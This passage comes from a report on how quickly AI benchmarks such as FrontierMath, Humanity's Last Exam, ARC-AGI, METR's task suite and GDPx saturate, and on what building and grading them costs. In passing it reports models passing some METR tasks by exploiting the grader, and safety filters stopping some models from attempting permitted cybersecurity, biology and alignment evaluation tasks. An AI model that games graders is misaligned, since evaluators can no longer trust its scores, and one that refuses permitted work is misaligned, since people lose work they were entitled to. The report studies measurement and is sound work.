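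Scores also depended on the harness. AgentWiki, an online wiki, reports that a Google system that coordinates several AI agents scored 48% on the old version, while the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% on its own. AgentWiki is a weak source for exact figures, but a gap like this is plausible when a system can make many attempts at a problem and check them.

The available evidence doesn't support the idea that access to the problems explains the rise for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 old private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. But Epoch AI found that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what we would expect if access had helped.

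QbitAI reports that Astra went on to solve the last remaining problem and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Even before that, scores on the tier did not always separate models clearly, because it has so few problems. Astra's lead of nearly 10 points over Fable 5 came from four problems, and a gap between two such scores must be about 11 points to be statistically significant.

### Humanity's Last Exam

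Humanity's Last Exam is the only test of broad knowledge in the table that has not saturated. SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026) gives early scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o, 4.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for o1, and roughly 40–50% for the best models by February 2026. OpenAI's September 2026 table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. The leading score on the text-only questions was 61.4% that month.

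The date when AI first passed 50% on the exam depends on the setup. In July 2025, xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents in parallel, but this was with tools and on the text-only questions. A single model without tools took more than six months longer to reach 50% on the full exam.

The exam has since begun to be replaced, although models haven't solved it. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of its index of model ability, which replaces the exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam's makers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68% and GPT-6 Astra had 64%. By 17 November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). These scores come from a different set of questions, so they don't extend the original curve.

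HLE-Diamond also suggests why the exam has lasted. Half of its questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Opus 5.5 and Astra both got 78% on the reasoning half, but only 58% and 50% on knowledge. A model can work out an unfamiliar proof, but not an obscure fact about bird anatomy that it never learned. If the same pattern holds for the full exam, its knowledge questions have made it last longer than its mathematics questions alone would have. Faulty questions may also be lowering the scores, in which case models have less room to improve than 65% implies.

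### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests all come from the ARC Prize Foundation and are designed to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. In the first version, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. Two people who took the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The first version lasted six years by the 90% rule, but for most of that time general-purpose models made hardly any progress. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 90% a year later. Astra now scores 98.5%. The test was unsaturated in 2023 mainly because models lacked the step-by-step reasoning it needed. Once they had it, their scores rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in two years.

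ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 and used harder puzzles of the same type. In a contest that year, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best reached 24% by November. Contest entries had to run on limited computing power, so a commercial model without that limit was able to pass 50% just a month later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, roughly matching the previous best, and Astra reached 95.0% in September.

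ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score reflects how many actions a system needs compared with first-time human players. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score as 0.51% at launch and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% later that month.

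On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same private games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write down. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses older parts of a long session. The 37-point difference is larger than the record score of six weeks earlier.

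Whether the benchmark is saturated depends on the harness. On Standard, Astra scores between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort the user selects. On Provider Adapter, the range is 96.7% to 99.9%, so Astra scores almost as high with no reasoning effort as it does at its best. ARC Prize now reports both scores but treats Standard as the like-for-like comparison between companies, and for that purpose the benchmark was still unsaturated in September. The Provider Adapter score is the relevant one for someone who needs an upper bound on what a deployed system can do, because users can switch on the features it relies on.

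OpenAI had raised the same issue in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In one game, no frontier model got past the first level under this setup, but Sol solved all six levels when it could keep its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's resulting score of 38.3% with its official 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%. Those comparisons appear to mix task sets. The 7.8% is from the private games, while the tripling is measured from Sol's 13.3% on the public games.

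François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, rejects harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he accepts general settings that any customer can use if the company reports them and the cost. The Decoder describes a test that supports this distinction, in which Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Zeng and colleagues claim 99% on the public games with a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3, which would have saturated the benchmark in July. But the foundation has not verified this result, and Zeng's team reran games with low scores using a stronger model and kept the better score.

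### How the rule changes the answer

With a 50% threshold instead of 90%, the useful lives are 61 months for ARC-AGI-1, 15 for MMLU and 4 for GPQA. The later tests range from about 3 months for SWE-bench Verified and Pro to about 11 for FrontierMath Tier 4. Useful lives do not decline steadily after 2020. GPQA has one of the shortest because it started at 39%, and on a four-choice test 50% is only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Tier 4 lasted longer because it started near zero.

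Measuring lifespan by when models reach human performance changes the ranking again. GPQA would have lasted 10 months, until o1 beat the experts. ARC-AGI-1 would have lasted over six years, because people score almost perfectly on it. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam would have no clear end date, because no single person could be expected to do well across all their subjects.

A stricter threshold of 95% makes less difference to how long the newest tests lasted. It adds about two months for ARC-AGI-2 and nothing for Tier 4 or ARC-AGI-3, because Astra passed both thresholds at once on those two tests. MMLU would never saturate under the stricter threshold because of its faulty questions.

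Benchmarks can also fall out of use, which a score threshold doesn't detect. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi lists nine benchmarks and indices from OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. None of the tests in the table is among them, though one of the indices includes HLE-Diamond. By that standard, even Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro may be close to falling out of use.

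### Whether useful lives have shortened

The seven completed lives in the table get shorter with each newer benchmark: 73, 39, 24, 18, 16, 14 and 5 months. Much of this pattern comes from when the measurement was taken. Six of the seven lives ended between November 2025 and September 2026, and when benchmarks of different ages end within the same ten months, the newest necessarily have the shortest lives. The list also leaves out any benchmark from March 2026 that lasts more than eight months, because its life would not be complete by November 2026. Humanity's Last Exam has already lasted longer than four of the seven, including one released before it.

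Comparing benchmarks at the same age avoids this problem. In the first 13 to 15 months after release, the best score rose from 44% to 60% on MMLU, from 39% to 88% on GPQA, from 8% to between 40% and 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 5% to 98% on Tier 4. Scores rose faster on the three newer tests than on MMLU, which agrees with the estimate by Ho and colleagues that capabilities have grown about twice as fast since April 2024. Among those three, though, a later release didn't always mean a faster rise, and part of Tier 4's rise came from corrections to its problems.

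Benchmark design seems to explain most of the remaining variation. Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam came out six months apart, and scores on both started below 10%, but Tier 4 is finished while Humanity's Last Exam has a third of its scale left. Models can train on checkable mathematics by trying many solutions and learning from the correct ones. The obscure facts that a thousand specialists contributed to Humanity's Last Exam offer fewer opportunities for this kind of training.

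The ARC-AGI series is the best evidence that benchmarks really are lasting less time, because one organisation made all three tests with the same goal and they lasted 73, 16 and 5 months. This comparison is also imperfect, because the first version went unsolved for years until a new type of model arrived, and the third is still unsolved on the stricter harness. Developers may also have trained for the new format after it became public. The Decoder cites Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well on a game with common mechanics but worse than the older model on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove it.

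Survivorship bias makes the older benchmarks look more durable than they were. People still talk about MMLU and ARC-AGI-1 partly because they lasted. GLUE, which saturated within a year, would have been prominent on a list drawn up in 2021. Many other tests from those years either saturated quickly or attracted too few results to measure how long they lasted. The recent entries became well known at launch, before anyone could tell how long they would last, so the table compares the longest-lasting old tests with a more typical group of new ones.

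The useful lives of benchmarks have probably shortened since 2019 and 2020, but these cases don't show that they have kept shortening among tests released since 2023. The three hard tests from the first seven months of 2025 have lasted 14 months, 16 months and at least 22 months. Builders planning the next test have only one completed case from 2026, and its useful life of five months depends on which harness is counted.

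## What expert-written question sets cost

Experts do most of the work of building question sets like GPQA and FrontierMath, but the builders have published only some of the costs. Below, a figure is *reported* if the builders or another source gave it, *derived* if it is calculated from reported figures, and *unknown* if no reliable number is available. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham recalls that it used to be "super easy" to make a benchmark on which scores started at zero. MMLU dates from that period and would be the natural low-cost starting point, but its cost, pay rates and lead time are unknown, so the comparison starts with GPQA.

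### GPQA

GPQA tested whether each question was sound and required expertise in its field. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, and other experts then reviewed them and tried to answer them. If specialists in the same field reach the author's answer, the question is probably sound. Skilled people from outside the field also tried the questions, with access to the web. If they fail, answering the question takes more than intelligence and a search engine. In Burnham's example, physicists should find the chemistry questions really hard.

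The gap between the experts' 65% and the non-experts' 34% suggests the method worked. The experts' misses are harder to interpret, because either the expert or the answer key may be wrong. Finding out which takes more expert time.

GPQA reportedly cost about $100,000 to build. No breakdown is given, so it is unclear what the figure covers, including whether it counts the salaries of the researchers who ran the project. Dividing it by the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond gives $505 per question (derived). Diamond is a subset of GPQA, so the cost per question for the full set was lower.

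Burnham thinks the money spent on GPQA was worth it, because GPQA outlasted some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks that saturated as soon as o1 was released. Careful checking may have helped GPQA last longer, but o1's step-by-step reasoning may also have been more useful for mathematics than for GPQA's subjects.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam paid question writers through prizes instead of hourly wages. It offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, for a total of $500,000 (reported), as well as co-authorship of the paper. The contributors came from 50 countries, and most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. At most 550 of the 2,500 public questions could have won prizes, so at least 78% cost nothing in prize money.

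Phan and colleagues first screened contributors' questions with AI models. They ran each text-only question on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and each question with an image on the four that could read images. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model answered it correctly, because that model might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options, and try again.

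The 70,000 logged attempts therefore include repeated tries at the same question, and average 28 per public question (derived). The number of attempts per accepted question is somewhat lower, because the organisers also kept a private set. At four to six models per attempt, the filter needed between 280,000 and 420,000 model answers. The computing cost of these answers is unknown.

The instructions estimated that each first-round human review would take three to five minutes. One to three reviews for each of the 13,000 questions that passed the model screening would take 650 to 3,250 hours (derived), or 16 to 78 minutes per public question. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Before release, the organisers also had experts audit two samples of 200 questions more thoroughly.

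The exam was much cheaper to check than GPQA. Its filter confirmed that models failed on a question, but the routine review didn't require another expert to solve it. The prize pool comes to $200 per public question (derived), less than half the figure for GPQA Diamond, even though the exam's questions were harder for models. Co-authorship replaced much of the pay, and the organisers left part of the checking until after release, when they paid people to report errors.

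It is unknown how long contributors spent on each question, how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI split the bill, or exactly how long the exam took to build. The six models used to filter questions included o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and the exam came out in January 2025. If the organisers used the same six models throughout, collection and review took about four months at most.

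### FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3

The first three tiers of FrontierMath originally had 300 problems, which range from undergraduate level to a level suited to an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that more than 70 mathematicians wrote the problems, while The Decoder reports more than 60.

The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, describes the required answer as a single exact number of at least about 20 digits. Epoch AI's rules are looser and accept other mathematical objects. A program can check either kind of answer, so nobody has to read a proof. He contrasts this with First Proof, which asks for proofs and releases problems in batches of ten because checking them takes experts so long. Automatically checked answers reduce the work of grading but make questions harder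 to write, since the writer has to find a research-level question whose solution ends in something a computer can compare.

The amount OpenAI paid for these problems is unknown. One informal estimate puts the cost between $400,000 and $2 million, but it assumes about 1,000 problems and takes its pay rates from job advertisements that Epoch AI may have written for a different benchmark. One Epoch advertisement for a project lead, *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking*, refers to FrontierMath as a separate but related project. The number of rejected problems and the hours per problem are also unknown.

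FrontierMath's dates are better documented. Epoch AI hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, to work on the benchmark in September 2024. It announced FrontierMath in November, with first results below 2%, and dates the complete set to 28 February 2025. That is about two months from his hiring to the first results and more than five to the full set (derived). Work may have started before he arrived, so both figures are minimums for the time since Epoch decided to build it. Epoch also ran a competition to obtain a human baseline. It paid each participant $150 for four and a half hours of problem-solving, about $33 an hour, and offered another $10,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*.

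### Tier 4

By April 2025, Glazer had found that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the existing problems. He then moved to Tier 4, according to Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. Problem writers would receive $7,500 for each problem o4-mini could not solve. They had to sign a nondisclosure agreement and discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan and later train on ordinary email.

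Progress was slow, so Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for the weekend of 17 and 18 May. It asked each of them to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. Participants would then work with colleagues in neighbouring fields to make the problems harder for AI to solve, and a panel of judges would assess the results alongside problems from earlier in the project.

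o4-mini did better than many of the meeting's participants expected. Ken Ono, a University of Virginia mathematician who helped lead the meeting and also consults for Epoch, posed what he called an open question in number theory, at the level of a good PhD problem. The model spent two minutes reviewing the related literature, worked through a simpler version and produced a correct solution about ten minutes after it started. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten questions it could not solve.

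Thirty people working for two days is 60 person-days, or six per successful question (derived), not counting preparation. The figure is rough because the participants also discussed and judged other problems. Still, it shows how much expert time question writing can take, even when the writers are excellent and can test their ideas on a model immediately.

Epoch dates the finished Tier 4 set to 1 July 2025, two to three months after the April results. The commission came earlier. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published while Epoch was still finalising part of the original set, already mentions that OpenAI had ordered harder problems. The time from commission to completion was therefore longer than the April start suggests, but its exact length is unknown.

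If all 50 problems earned the reward, the authors received $375,000 (derived). This excludes travel, judging and Epoch's salaries. Epoch later removed seven problems, so the authors' pay would come to about $8,700 for each of the remaining 43.

### What OpenAI received for its money

OpenAI owns the 300 original problems. Epoch says it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, and the investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Under the agreement, Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI can see all the problem statements and all but 50 of the solutions.

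According to *Thinking Machines*, the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Such a promise is hard for outsiders to verify, so the independent check depends on the withheld solutions. For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems, or 42%, compared with 17% of the original set. A score on only 20 problems is imprecise, however. For a model that solves half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way.

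Secrecy about the funding also damaged Epoch's relationship with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Many of them had not known that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's role, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch told contributors that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership. A builder that needs the same few specialists for its next benchmark has a practical reason, as well as an ethical one, to disclose its funding.

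### Cost per question and per month

The table uses the useful lives from the previous section.

| | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spending | About $100,000 (reported) | $500,000 in prizes (reported) | Unknown | $375,000 in authors' rewards (derived) |
| Questions at release | 198 (reported) | 2,500 public (reported) | 300 (reported) | 50 (reported) |
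| Attempts per question kept | Unknown | About 28 (derived) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Writing hours per question | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Funder | Unknown | Split between organisers unknown | OpenAI; Nat Friedman for the pilot (reported) | OpenAI (reported) |
| Lead time | Unknown | Unknown | At least 2 months to first results (derived) | At least 2 months (derived) |
| Spending per question | $505 (derived) | $200 (derived) | Unknown | $7,500 (reported) |
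| Useful life | 24 months (derived) | 22 months so far (derived) | Unknown | 14 months (derived) |
| Spending per month of useful life | $4,200 (derived) | $22,700 and falling (derived) | Unknown | $26,800 (derived) |

The GPQA figure may be a total, but the figures for Humanity's Last Exam and Tier 4 include only prizes and rewards, so the two newer benchmarks cost more than their figures show. Even on these incomplete figures, Tier 4 cost over six times as much as GPQA per month of useful life.

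The difference is even larger per question. Each Tier 4 problem cost about $536 per month of useful life, compared with $21 for a GPQA Diamond question and $9 for one from Humanity's Last Exam. Tier 4 was affordable partly because it was small. Author payments alone would have come to $3.75 million for 500 problems at the same reward, assuming enough mathematicians could have written them.

These figures don't show that spending more makes a benchmark last longer. Tier 4 cost the most per question and saturated in the least time of the three, while Humanity's Last Exam, which had the cheapest questions, has not saturated. In mathematics, where models were improving quickly, the more expensive questions were harder for models at release.

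### Why harder questions cost more

Tier 4 problems cost more partly because fewer people can write them. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, where the typical prize was $500 or nothing. Live Science describes the people who could write Tier 4 problems as a small group worldwide. They have other work, and the problems they spend time on may earn them nothing. If one attempt in three succeeds, a $7,500 reward is worth $2,500 per attempt.

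Better models also rule out more drafts, because they answer more of them correctly. Suppose a draft costs *d* to write and *r* to review, models fail on a share *f* of drafts, and reviewers accept a share *a* of the drafts they see. Each accepted question then costs (*d*/*f* + *r*)/*a*. With $500 for writing, $200 for review and half of reviewed drafts accepted, a question costs $2,400 if models fail on half the drafts and $10,400 if they fail on a tenth. In a prize competition, the question writers bear most of this increase, so the organisers' budget understates the work involved. Eventually, fewer people will submit questions or the organisers will have to raise the reward.

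The same filter makes checking more important. A question with a wrong stored answer will nearly always pass the filter, because even a correct response from a model counts as a failure. Suppose 5% of drafts have wrong answers. If 18.6% of all drafts pass, as in Humanity's Last Exam, about 27% of the questions that pass are faulty. If models improve until only 10% pass, half of those questions are faulty, even though the question writers are as careful as before. Reviewers then have to find more errors among the questions that are hardest to check.

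Few people can do that checking. He says one of the public Tier 4 problems, written by Ono, would not make sense to most mathematicians outside number theory. A single expert may not be enough, because in audits of Humanity's Last Exam, one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. If a specialist takes two eight-hour days to solve a FrontierMath problem, that is 240 times as long as a four-minute review, and a builder who wants two independent solutions has to pay for that time twice.

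## What agent tasks and human baselines cost

An agent task can cost very little to write, because it can often be based on work that programmers and freelancers have already done. Most of the expense comes from checking that the task is fair, timing people on it, and running and grading AI systems on it.

### Checking tasks that came for free

Jimenez and colleagues had to write very little to build SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, each problem comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects and is paired with the code change that resolved it. The projects' existing tests could grade solutions, and software could do most of the filtering.

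The drawback is that programmers wrote this material for their own work, not as an exam. They write bug reports for colleagues who already know the project, and tests to check one particular fix. A report may call for an error message, while the test accepts only the original programmer's wording. OpenAI describes tests so specific that they could reject a correct solution.

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI paid 93 experienced Python developers to review a random sample of 1,699 problems, with three developers on each. They rated how clear the description was and whether the tests would accept any reasonable solution. OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the sample, which left about 540 problems (derived), and chose 500 of them. One reviewer's serious objection was enough to remove a problem, so the high rejection rate reflects a strict rule as well as poor tasks.

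Reviewing each problem three times took 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every problem kept (derived). The amount OpenAI paid is unknown. If a review took half an hour and a developer earned $75 an hour, the total would have been about $190,000, or $380 per problem kept. The tasks themselves were free, but checking each one kept would then have cost three-quarters as much as a GPQA Diamond question.

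The developers also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each fix, but OpenAI didn't time anyone doing it. An estimate is enough to sort tasks into easy and hard. METR needs something more precise, because it expresses its time horizon in human working time.

### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues built METR's original suite of 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST and cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Seven came from RE-Bench and are open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. The other 66 were new tasks that take people less than a minute, which METR needed to place early models on the scale.

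METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR hires professionals to measure how long its tasks take. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent and work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in four and nine hours, the length is six hours. METR thinks these times probably overstate how long someone who knows the project would need, because its contractors start without any background.

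Human baselines for agent tasks take a lot of skilled labour. In *HCAST* (2025), Rein, Becker and colleagues reported 563 human attempts totalling more than 1,500 hours. For *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts and paid about $1,855 per attempt, or $232 an hour. The human attempts at its seven tasks alone therefore cost about $132,000 (derived), more than the reported cost of GPQA.

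Kwa and colleagues report more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. At RE-Bench's hourly rate, that time would cost almost $590,000. The actual cost was probably lower, since RE-Bench needed unusually specialised people. These figures don't include writing the tasks or building their graders.

### Why so few long tasks have measured times

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15, and revised 53 others, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removals and revisions addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could pass by exploiting the grader. The added tasks were existing HCAST tasks that were not in the original study but later passed METR's quality checks.

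The number of tasks in the suite that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured human times fell from six to five. METR had not successfully timed anyone on the other 26, so their times are estimates.

METR doesn't explain why it measured so few, but cost may be one reason. If a task takes 16 hours and half the people who try it fail, METR would need six attempts to time three successful ones, or up to 96 hours of work. At RE-Bench's rate, that would cost about $22,000, compared with $1,400 for a one-hour task with the same failure rate. Doing this for all 26 tasks would cost about $580,000, even if none took longer than 16 hours. METR would also have to find people with the right skills who could spare two or more working days.

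In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human task times, which widened the confidence intervals on the models' time horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

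The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same amount shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. METR's data are therefore better evidence about how fast models are improving than about whether a particular model can do a day's work. However, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test, the human times for those tasks would be too short and the slope would be wrong too.

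### How METR's suite ran out

The extra long tasks initially helped. METR reported that the new suite cut the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. Then Opus 4.6 came out in February, and the upper end of its interval was 66 hours, or 5.5 times its estimated horizon, a higher ratio than Opus 4.5 had with the old suite.

This happened because METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve that relates a task's length to the model's chance of completing it. The model failed so few tasks that the estimate depended heavily on about a dozen tasks, and adding more tasks the model could solve would have made little difference.

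METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already calls the expanded suite "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR released the expanded suite ten months after the original, and the expanded suite could reliably measure the best models for just over three months.

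On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, though these lengths are again estimates. In the more than six months since METR's notice in May, AI companies had released several stronger models, and METR's chart could not show how long a task the best of them could do.

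The update also includes tasks that a program can't grade. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. They found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, which suggests that these tasks have plenty of headroom. The cost is that every attempt now takes time from the same specialists who build the tests. Hiring more of them is difficult, even with money available. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation had struggled to find enough researchers despite the funds it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

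### Using professional work as the test

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests whether models can produce the documents, spreadsheets and other files that professionals make at work. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output, then chose 44 well-paid occupations within them that mostly involve knowledge work and together earn $3 trillion a year. Practitioners averaging 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own jobs, and other experts reviewed the tasks over several rounds.

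OpenAI's benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and each takes an expert seven hours on average. Doing every task once therefore takes about 9,240 hours (derived), more than three times the hours of human work in METR's original study. This excludes time spent writing instructions and reviewing tasks. How much OpenAI paid for the benchmark is unknown.

Most of these tasks have no single correct answer, so a professional in the same occupation compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The grader picks the better one and explains the choice in writing. OpenAI found that each assessment took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86. Grading one model on the 220 tasks that OpenAI published would take 400 hours and cost about $19,000 (derived), not including the cost of running the model.

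The result is also noisy. Human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on the published tasks, according to Under30CEO, a business website. If one piece of work is always better and graders make mistakes independently, 71% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. A model that was better on every task would then win only about 82% of comparisons. Measured differences between models shrink by about a third, and detecting them takes about 2.4 times as many comparisons. OpenAI offers a cheap automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but it doesn't remove the disagreement.

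Pairwise comparison can extend a test's useful life because once models regularly beat the human work, OpenAI can replace it with a stronger model's output and continue ranking systems. But the test then no longer compares models with people, which was much of the reason for paying experts to do the tasks. The tasks can also still become dated. In October 2026, 13 months after GDPval's release, Artificial Analysis dropped its own version of the benchmark from its index.

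The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains longer projects, chosen with less attention to which sectors matter most. Its 240 projects come mainly from freelancers, who supplied the client's instructions, the source files and the finished work. The projects cover fields such as animation, architecture, game development and audio production. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, but half took less than 12 hours and half cost $200 or less.

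Altogether, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The average price is about $22 an hour, a tenth of what METR paid the RE-Bench experts. Clients had usually paid for the work already, so this was a cheap way to get very long tasks with human completion times. The times are less trustworthy than METR's, though, because the freelancers reported their own and only one person did each project.

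The projects came from existing work, as SWE-bench's did, but an animated advertisement doesn't come with automatic tests. Three people therefore compare each AI system's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system at release, an agent called Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Graders can reject most failures fairly quickly when files are missing or unusable. As systems improve, more of the work will need a close look, so grading will probably become more expensive as the results become more informative.

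### GDPx and its 14 suppliers

In November 2026, the semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, intended as a successor to GDPval. GDPval tasks give the model everything it needs in the instructions, while GDPx tasks place the agent in a simulated workplace where it has to find the information itself. Under30CEO describes a finance task in which a private equity fund buys around 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. The default time limit is eight hours.

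In SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) write that making a sound task in finance or cybersecurity that the best models solve less than 20% of the time takes someone who knows the field. Anyone can make a task that models fail by leaving out necessary information or writing a bad grader. SemiAnalysis therefore got its 206 tasks in 11 domains from 14 specialist companies. *GDPx* lists LatchBio for biology, Chakra for law and three separate suppliers for chip design among them. SemiAnalysis accepted only suppliers whose work passed its quality checks the first time, according to Under30CEO. The experts' hours, their pay and the cost of the tasks are unknown.

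Buying from specialists reduces the time a builder spends recruiting experts in 11 fields, but it also creates a conflict of interest. The technology site Tamindir reports in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that the suppliers are start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. A supplier that makes chip-design tasks for GDPx may sell similar ones to the companies whose models are tested. Those models could then improve on GDPx more than on chip design in general, even if no GDPx tasks leaked. A private test set wouldn't prevent this, though there is no evidence that it has happened.

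Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by 26 November. These scores leave a lot of headroom, but the order at the top is less certain than they suggest. If all 206 tasks counted equally and each model tried each task once, two models scoring near 12% would have to differ by about six points for the gap to be statistically significant. SemiAnalysis uses three attempts, which narrows that margin somewhat, but not enough to separate the three leaders at launch.

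The scores also depend on whether models will attempt the tasks, not just on ability. Safety filters stop some models from attempting cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, and Tamindir reports that GPT-6 Astra moves into first place when those three domains are excluded. In law and finance, nearly every model scored zero, so without partial credit, expert work on the hardest tasks can't yet distinguish one model from another. Kan and colleagues get more information from these two domains by giving partial credit in an alternative ranking.

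### What one run costs

A benchmark's builder pays for the tasks once, but testing costs more money with each model. If a benchmark has n tasks and costs B to build, then building it and testing m models with r attempts per task costs B + m·n·r·(c + g), where c is the computing cost of one attempt and g is the cost of grading it. For exam questions, c and g are so small that B is most of the total. For long agent tasks c is large, and g is large when people have to judge the work.

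The table uses Tamindir's average costs per task for GDPx. The last two columns are derived, and the cost per solved task is approximate because GDPx weights each domain equally.

| Model | Score at launch | Cost per task | One attempt at all 206 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | $51.41 | $10,600 | $430 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $3,400 | $150 |
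| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $11,100 | $560 |

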